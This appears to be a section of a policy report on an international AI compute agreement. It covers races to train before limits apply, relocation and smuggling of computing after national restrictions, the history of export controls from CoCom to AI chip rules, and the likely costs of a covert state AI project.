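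The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol limited hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. It based China's allowance largely on the country's output from 2020 to 2022, which were still in the future. Chinese producers expanded and sold at very low prices in those years to win larger shares of that allowance.

A fixed cap such as the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ operations doesn't depend on past activity, so a backdated baseline would have to work differently. The parties could forbid the use of any model trained above the cap after the day talks began, even if the training was legal at the time. They could also base each country's share of permitted computing on the chips it held before that day. Companies would then have less to gain from a rush they could not hide. These measures would do little to deter a government that wanted a model for secret military use.

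A law can reward developers for releasing models before its rules take effect. The European Union's AI Act introduced duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but it gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models they had already released.

An immediate freeze works better when governments can impose it without warning, as Washington did with the H20 chip. Treaties are harder to keep secret. The parties could still agree to a temporary halt on the first day of talks, which would prevent a rush during the negotiations but also remove a reluctant government's reason to finish them quickly. If a freeze is impossible, it helps to keep the time between signing and the limit taking effect short. The 1963 test ban took effect about two months after signature, while the threshold treaty's limit took almost 21 months.

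### Short gaps and fast progress

Felling a pine a few years early destroys a known amount of habitat, but the harm from one more year of AI training depends on how fast AI is improving, and some forecasters think it is improving very fast. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", covers forecasts for AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than do without it. One of its authors had moved their median forecast for such AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

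The Montreal Protocol's first freeze began more than 21 months after governments signed it. If they signed an AI treaty in December 2026 with the same delay, its limits would start around September 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects the systems to arrive. Forecasts that move this much in a year could easily be wrong, but governments would have to choose the delay before they knew whether the forecasts were right.

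Even a few months before a limit takes effect could matter. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes for hidden clusters, a company with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, in under three hours. In the 120 days the draft gives parties to register their clusters, the company could perform about 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit. The trained model would remain usable after the limit began.

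Beliefs about the pace of progress also affect how hard developers rush. A company that expects slow progress loses little by stopping at the deadline. One that expects AI to take over AI research within a year may see the time before the limit takes effect as its last chance to reach that point before its rivals, and a government that agrees may not want to stop it.

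## Computing that moves abroad or out of sight when one country restricts it

A company that cannot finish its work before a limit takes effect may be able to move it abroad or continue it secretly at home. Since 2019, China has banned Bitcoin mining, Singapore has paused new data centers, and the United States has restricted exports of AI chips. In each case one government acted largely alone, and analysts have estimated where the computing went.

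### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess at a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second and earn coins for correct guesses. The machines need little besides cheap electricity, so miners move them readily. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that many Chinese miners moved with the seasons. Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent over the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap.

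In June 2021 the Chinese government ordered Bitcoin miners to stop. The table shows three countries' shares of world mining. The last row comes from Hashrate Index, a data service of the mining company Luxor, and the other rows come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's index.

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
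| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | About 1.6% |

Mining was already growing in the United States and Kazakhstan before the ban, so not all of the later growth there came from Chinese machines. The ban cut mining worldwide only briefly. The network's total computing power fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's whole share at the time, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). It had almost returned to its earlier level by late December, and it set a record in February 2022.

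China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining went from zero in August 2021 to 22.3 percent in September. Miners could not have built that many hidden sites in a month, so the jump probably reflects how the Cambridge index locates them. The index used data from a few pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines' work and share the earnings. These pools told Cambridge where their members seemed to be connecting from, so a miner who connected through a server in another country appeared to be there. In August, the index gave Germany and Ireland more than 4 percent each, though neither had much known mining.

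The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that a good number of Chinese miners kept working in secret, at first connecting through foreign servers. As they grew more confident, they switched to local servers, which are faster and so let them earn slightly more. But the fall in the network's total computing power does not depend on where miners claim to be, so most miners in China probably switched off in June 2021. Some of the recovery that summer may have come from the same miners restarting in China.

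Kazakhstan could not keep all the miners it gained. Power cuts in late 2021 and an internet shutdown in early 2022 forced many to stop, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered operators.

Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the software they run, so it relies less on IP addresses. It still ranks China third, five years into the ban. By these estimates, hidden mining in China has almost three times the computing power it had in January 2022, although newer machines are each far more powerful. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that China's hidden mining shrank by 8 percent over the past year and points to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low Bitcoin prices have also pushed miners everywhere to turn off older machines.

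A survey would have missed most of this mining, because miners who are breaking the law have little reason to answer one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms, and the United States accounted for 75.4 percent of the activity they reported, about twice its share in Hashrate Index's estimates.

### Singapore's pause and the boom in Johor

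Singapore stopped allowing new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity. It had about 1,000 megawatts of capacity in 2021, according to *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) by the law firm Rajah & Tann. Dunn (2022) reported in *Singapore's moratorium on new data center builds lifts, but what's next?* that the government lifted the pause in January 2022 but promised to be "more selective" about new projects.

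Meanwhile, developers were looking across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. w.media's *Johor* cites figures from the research firm DC Byte showing that capacity there grew from 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 to more than 1,500 in 2024. The later figure includes sites still under construction or only planned, so it may overstate the spillover from Singapore. Another firm, Structure Research, counted less than 400 megawatts under contract at the end of 2023 and more than 2,300 since then.

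Most of this growth therefore came after Singapore lifted its pause. GDS, one of the early large developers, broke ground in Johor in April 2022, three months after the announcement. Johor also had land, cheaper power and a land link to Singapore. The trade site BeBeez credits the AI boom that followed ChatGPT as much as Singapore's overflow, and the law firm Mallesons says that American cloud companies have put $23.3 billion into Malaysia. The pause probably started Johor's growth, and demand for AI then increased it far more than Singapore's restrictions alone could have.

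### Training abroad and smuggled chips

Since November 2023 the United States has required a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a data center elsewhere. But a Chinese company could usually rent chips that someone else owned abroad. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on Chinese use of Southeast Asian computing, describes a common compromise in which companies train models overseas and run them in China. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls.

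*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. This estimate is uncertain because the share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

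The American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires licenses for chips going to five more countries and covers data centers anywhere that use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had hurried to rent more capacity the week before the rule took effect. By December 1 Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported. It is too early to know whether the Chinese companies renting there will leave, or where they would go.

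Smuggled chips are harder to count. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips and blended them. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by what each probably sells. The two results, about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, are fairly close. But the first depends on a guess, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, that between 10 and 80 percent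 of smuggling is discovered.

American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. In a Florida case, prosecutors say 400 older Nvidia chips got through between October 2024 and January 2025 and law enforcement stopped two more shipments. The Supermicro case alone accounts for half the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases, so shutting down a few large operations could reduce smuggling a good deal.

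Smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, and Epoch AI thinks tighter controls were part of the reason. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, some Chinese buyers turned to illegal chips. The new limits on renting could also push buyers toward smuggled chips. That would make Chinese AI harder to monitor, because the American government can put pressure on a data center operator in Malaysia but has little control over a smuggled server inside China.

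### How much moved, hid and stopped

| Restriction | How fast activity moved | How much stayed hidden | How much stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on Bitcoin mining | World total nearly recovered in six months | About a fifth of world mining in early 2022, an eighth in 2026 | China's share fell from 46% to 12%, with no lasting fall worldwide |
| Singapore's pause on data centers | Over several years, mostly after the pause ended | None known | New building in Singapore until 2022 |
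| American chip controls | Rented computing abroad reached about 23% of China's total by 2026 | Perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | Unknown |

A large Bitcoin mining industry has survived illegally in China, even though the government can search any building in the country. This is discouraging for a ban on computing, but Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to hide. Each machine works on its own, so miners can spread their machines across small sites, some off the public grid. Developers normally train the largest AI models on thousands of closely linked chips, which are harder to disperse.

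The chip controls probably stopped more than the other two restrictions did. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even with the smuggled chips. Chinese companies would surely have bought more if they could, though nobody knows how much more. The United States could also restrict users abroad because the most advanced chips depend on American designs, whereas China's mining ban could not reach miners who left the country.

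### States that stay outside an AI agreement

A country that refused to join an AI agreement could attract AI development as Kazakhstan attracted Bitcoin mining. MIRI describes several risks of this in a post about its draft agreement. Members might secretly send research there, and a few leading scientists could move there and greatly strengthen a small program. Companies there could also charge less for AI services because they would avoid the cost of safety rules, which would lead companies in member states to lobby their governments to leave. MIRI accepts that a pause without worldwide coverage cannot remove the danger entirely, because one reckless project outside it could be enough to cause a disaster.

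MIRI argues that the agreement needs the countries that have the chips more than it needs every country. The few companies that design and make advanced chips, and the three that dominate the memory those chips require, are in the United States and countries close to it. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider could not make comparable chips, and those it already had would gradually wear out. Inspections of members' large clusters would also keep an outsider from renting time on them, as Chinese companies do now.

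The smuggling estimates are weaker evidence against this plan than they seem. Most of the buyers were in China, a rich country with a huge AI industry, and under the plan China would help enforce the controls. Few buyers outside the plan could pay as much.

But a small leak could matter because the draft's limits are so low. Epoch AI counts the 400 chips in the Florida case as 126 H100-equivalents. At the speed the draft assumes for hidden clusters, they could reach its cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three months. A state would need far more computing to compete with today's best models, unless its researchers found much better algorithms. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years to close the gap through better algorithms.

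A large project outside the agreement would also need electricity. Kazakhstan took in Chinese miners faster than its grid could supply them, and Singapore paused data center construction over power. But a country with spare power can become important quickly, even if it seemed too small to matter when the agreement began. Johor, in Malaysia, was a minor location in 2021 and was contracting for gigawatts within five years. Malaysia would be reluctant to stay outside the agreement, though, because its data centers depend on American chips and on American and Chinese tenants.

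MIRI's proposal would restrict people as well as machines. Member countries would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and could arrest those who moved abroad to continue it. They would also pay for former AI developers to do safer work, which would make it more expensive for an outsider to hire them. These measures might deter people who want to come home one day. They would do less to stop those willing to emigrate for good, some of whom might leave before the rules took effect.

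The surest way to limit displacement is to leave few countries where developers can move their computing. Besides the access to computing that its draft offers, MIRI would give smaller countries technical help and have the United States and China bear most of the early cost of monitoring. In addition to the draft's other penalties, members would ban AI services from countries that still refused to join. The post's examples of how the world can deal with holdouts, North Korea and Iran, are not encouraging, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium.

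MIRI is most worried about a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. If members of the agreement found out, they would probably try to sabotage the project. If they doubted sabotage would work and still had chips of their own, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

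## Technology denial and self-reliance, from CoCom to AI chip controls

The MIRI draft would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement for as long as it lasted, possibly decades, which would give them time to build their own industry. Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, and the United States restricted satellite exports from 1999 and AI chip exports from 2022. People still argue about whether each of these restrictions weakened the target or pushed it to develop its own technology.

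### The Cold War embargo

The West coordinated its embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which governments agreed to set up in 1949 and kept until 1994. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each government refused export licenses for those goods under its own law. A member that wanted an exception had to ask the others, and any of them could veto it.

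CoCom had no treaty and no penalties for members. Under the U.S. Battle Act of 1951, a country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid, but presidents granted exceptions rather than cut off allies.

After China entered the Korean War, CoCom members refused to sell it about 200 goods that they would sell to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped these extra restrictions in 1957, arguing that China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union, and other members followed. The United States kept a near-total embargo on China until 1971.

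China's nuclear weapons program initially relied on Soviet help. In June 1959 Moscow refused to hand over a prototype atomic bomb it had promised, and the next year it withdrew its experts. China tested its own bomb in 1964 under the code name 596, for the year and month of the refusal. Losing Soviet help clearly strengthened China's resolve, although Soviet equipment and training had already brought its scientists much of the way to a bomb.

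Soviet computing went differently. The BESM-6, a Soviet design of the late 1960s, ran at about a million operations a second, roughly a third of the speed of the best American machine of 1964. Around that time Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, mainly because so much software already existed for it. The copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Elbrus-2, a leading Soviet supercomputer of the mid-1980s, still fell short of the peak speed of the American Cray-1 of 1976.

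Soviet self-reliance was limited. The country built its own computers but copied IBM's designs, so its machines came out later than the originals. When trade opened up around 1990, Soviet buyers chose imported personal computers, and much of the domestic industry collapsed.

It is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Seymour Goodman, an American specialist on Soviet computing, attributed much of it to the Soviet economy, in which factories had quotas to fill and little reason to satisfy customers. Some companies also evaded the embargo. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly equipped a Leningrad shipyard to mill quieter submarine propellers. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies judged that espionage and diversion mattered more to Soviet acquisition of Western technology than legal trade did. It also estimated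 that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

CoCom probably set Soviet computing back some years. But the Soviet computer industry was already bad at innovating, so CoCom's record is weak evidence of how export controls affect a country with strong companies and a large market.

### Satellites without American parts

After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped Chinese engineers work out why. Members of Congress feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles. A new law put commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons, starting in March 1999.

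American manufacturers then lost market share, though figures for the loss vary with the measure. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the American share of commercial communications satellites at 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent afterward. The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group, estimates that the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005.

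A European satellite with even one American part now needed an American license, and had no realistic chance of getting one for a Chinese launch. The French company that became Thales Alenia Space therefore designed a satellite that was supposed to have no such parts and sold it as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets launched several. The company gave up the label in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified some components as free of the restrictions.

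American sales would have suffered around 1999 even without the law, because the telecommunications boom ended and European satellite makers merged into stronger rivals. Industry lobbyists had reason to blame the law for everything. In a 2007 US government survey, space companies reported losing roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales to the controls, a small amount for an industry that earned most of its money from the US government. The law probably caused part of the decline and sped up the rest.

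The manufacturers that learned to build satellites without American parts were mostly European, although the U.S. export controls had never targeted Europe. Congress let the president relax the controls in 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the U.S. Munitions List the next year, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

### American chip rules since 2022

Washington was withholding chip technology from China before it wrote rules about AI. In 2018 it briefly cut off the telecommunications company ZTE, which nearly shut down. In 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, China's largest telecommunications equipment maker, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The AI rules followed in October 2022 and have since expanded "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster.

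| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred Nvidia's best AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Barred those versions by limiting total computing speed | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Barred high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Chinese companies lived on stockpiles |
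| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Washington reversed itself in July in return for a share of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Eased licensing for the much better H200 | Beijing held most of the chips back |
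| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Beijing warned of countermeasures |

The November 2026 rule covers data centers, or linked groups of them, that supply Chinese customers with computing equal to more than about 760 H100 chips. Operators who already supply more have 90 days to get a license. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate the day after the U.S. Commerce Department filed the rule.

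China's ability to retaliate has already affected American policy. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronics. Within weeks, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" between the two countries.

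Export policy has also shifted for commercial reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A Chinese company planning five years ahead could not know what it would be allowed to buy, which is a good reason to want a local supplier, even a worse one.

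### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips for it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
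| Peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300, in quadrillion low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Its newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expects the gap in peak speed to widen to about 17.5 times next year, when Nvidia's new generation arrives.

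Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it makes fine patterns with older machines in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more defects. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Defects also limit how big a chip SMIC can make economically, because one flaw can ruin a whole piece of silicon. In Epoch AI's illustration, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips working. By the same arithmetic, about 18 percent would work at 665 square millimeters, the size of each of the two main pieces of silicon in last year's Ascend, and about 35 percent at 400, the size in this year's. Epoch AI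 thinks Huawei shrank the pieces for this reason.

SMIC could still make many of the dies used in Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, about 240,000 have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 use a slower type that China can make, and about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled.

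Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would have 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

In response to export controls, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that two layers of older transistors take up the space of one. It can still buy most of the bonding machines this requires because the controls do not cover them. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. But Huawei does not expect a folded AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia should be stacking denser layers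 by 2028.

In September 2026 Huawei also moved the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper credits the controls with spurring a whole industry to innovate. But Huawei admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

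### Would China have done this anyway?

China's government wanted its own chip industry well before the 2022 export controls. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a plan to increase domestic production in ten high-tech sectors, which covered electric vehicles as well as chips. China built a world-leading electric vehicle industry even though nobody was withholding electric vehicles from it. So a self-reliance policy is not by itself evidence that export controls backfired.

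Spending gives a slightly better test. The 2014 fund had about 139 billion yuan, the second, in 2019, about 204 billion, and the third, in 2024, about 344 billion. The second was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, so the actual fund was about 15 percent above the earlier trend. This comparison is crude because it rests on three numbers, and because the United States had already acted against ZTE and Huawei before the 2019 fund, so the earlier period wasn't free of American pressure.

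Company spending shows a similar pattern. SMIC's capital spending rose from $4.5 billion in 2021 to about $6.4 billion in 2022, mostly before the October rules, and then to about $7.5 billion in 2023. Purchases of chipmaking equipment in China rose from just under $30 billion in 2021 to almost $50 billion in 2024, but some of that was stockpiling and much of it went into factories for ordinary chips. SMIC had also reached a 7-nanometer process, the class it still uses for Ascend chips, by the summer of 2022, when analysts found it in a Bitcoin-mining chip.

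The controls seem to have changed the behavior of Chinese AI companies more than that of the Chinese state. Beijing had long wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips, but they had mostly ignored this because Nvidia's chips were better and came with CUDA, software that developers everywhere already knew. Epoch AI describes how this could now reverse. Companies short of computing power would run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips and help find and fix faults in its software. As Huawei's products improved, more companies would switch.

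China's move to its own AI chips has not got very far. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with the company's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still use Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

Chinese developers are also fairly open about what holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while American companies could devote far more to research. Developers have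 an interest in complaining, since complaints may win them import permits or subsidies. But their purchases are consistent with what they say. In October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

### Chips that Beijing turned away

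The American decision to sell the H200 to China tested whether sales could reverse the effects of denial. Supporters hoped that access to good American chips would keep Chinese developers from moving to Huawei. Lutnick had said in 2025 that the aim of selling the weaker H20 was to get them "addicted" to American technology.

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then imposed its own limits. It let the first chips in only in August 2026, and each company must keep most of its allowance, which may be as much as 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Officials told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should use Chinese chips first for running them.

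By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, AsiaOne reported. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so together those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. On November 17 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

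Few governments short of computing power would leave that many chips in a warehouse. Beijing apparently considers dependence on Washington worse than a few years of shortage, and the sudden American reversals since 2022 must have strengthened that view. It may also have other motives, since Chinese regulators have raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips, and holding the chips back gives Beijing something to bargain with. Whatever the motive, ending the denial did not restore China's earlier dependence.

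Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market was on course to fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei at about half. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). American controls and Chinese import limits both caused this shift, and their effects are hard to separate because each government was reacting to the other.

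Refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei a protected home market, much as a tariff would, while refusing to sell chipmaking tools and memory keeps Huawei from making enough chips to fill it. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that China's shortage of computing is still widening, so for now the restrictions on tools and memory are having the larger effect.

### Close in models, far behind in chips

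Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. Most estimates of the gap measure open-weight models, which anyone can download, because leading Chinese developers often release their models that way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched a given model's score on an index of test results. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368.

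Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap.

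Analysts also disagree about how the gap has changed. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, shows the gap peaking at almost ten months in December 2024 and then staying between about two and three and a half months. If the controls were steadily setting Chinese developers back, the gap should be growing, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that.

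Chinese models can trail the leading ones by months despite a 25-fold gap in chip production, for several reasons. Chinese companies train on Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, as well as on Chinese ones. A single training run takes a small part of a country's computing power, so a company with enough for one good run can release a strong model and still struggle to serve it to many users. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower knows which methods worked and can train on the leading models' outputs.

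Plentiful chips don't guarantee a place at the frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon designs its own AI chips and can buy Nvidia's freely. Perhaps Amazon put less effort into it, or keeps better models private. Raschka notes that the leading companies may also have reached their scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer than the public one.

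How much the controls achieved therefore depends on which danger they were meant to prevent. If the danger is that a particular capability exists at all, the controls have delayed it by months. For example, if a new American model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, by these estimates a model anyone can download might do the same within three to ten months. If the danger comes from scale, such as running a million copies of a model to do AI research, a chip shortage matters much more, and the controls have probably held China back a good deal.

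Huawei's growth poses another problem for an agreement among the leading powers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei cannot yet meet China's demand, so it has little to offer a country that the United States cuts off. By 2030 it might have enough chips to replace the American supply.

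## How much secrecy would cost a frontier AI project

The earlier worked example assumed that hiding an AI project halves its chance of success. Nobody has measured this covert penalty for AI, since no government has publicly caught another running a secret frontier project. Researchers can estimate parts of it, mainly by counting chips and working out what satellites would detect.

### What a hidden project would lack

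A hidden project would be short of chips above all. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents are less than two days' worth of Nvidia's current output.

A secret project would also have trouble hiding its electricity use and heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, which implies about 100 megawatts for 100,000. A building holding that many chips needs cooling equipment that looks out of place for its size. A project limited to small sites would have to train one model across several of them, which is slower because the chips constantly exchange results.

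Skilled people are scarce even for companies that hire openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. A secret project could recruit only those willing to join and able to keep quiet.

Losing customers would hurt a company more than a state. Buying 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16. That is less than a third of the highest estimate of what Iraq spent on its bomb program. A large country could pay that without revenue from customers, but it would miss what developers learn when millions of people use their models and find faults.

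Secrecy also slows the work. Iraq's scientists knew by 1987 that they would miss Saddam's deadline, and nobody outside the program could tell him. No one has estimated how much this would slow an AI project. The effect may be smaller, because developers can test a model as they train it, which gives them clearer feedback than a centrifuge project does.

### A centrifuge plant and a data center

Most of the evidence on secret programs comes from nuclear weapons. An AI project differs from an enrichment plant in several ways, some of which make secrecy harder and others easier.

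| | Uranium enrichment plant | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Little power use, but uranium particles that inspectors can find years later | Heavy power use and heat at large sites, very little at small ones |
| Where the equipment comes from | Iraq and Iran learned to build centrifuges themselves | A few companies make nearly all advanced chips |
| How long the work takes | Years to build the plant, then weeks for the last step | Months for a training run once the chips are in place |
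| What it produces | A fixed amount of uranium | A file that anyone with access can copy |

AI is easier to control because most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet, but few states could replace 100,000 advanced chips if those suppliers refused to sell.

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because training takes so little time that a hidden run might finish before anyone had a reason to look. Saddam Hussein's secret nuclear program would have needed 12 or 13 years to make the material for its first bomb, which gave other governments a long time to notice. In Taiwan, American officials found something suspicious five times in 15 years.

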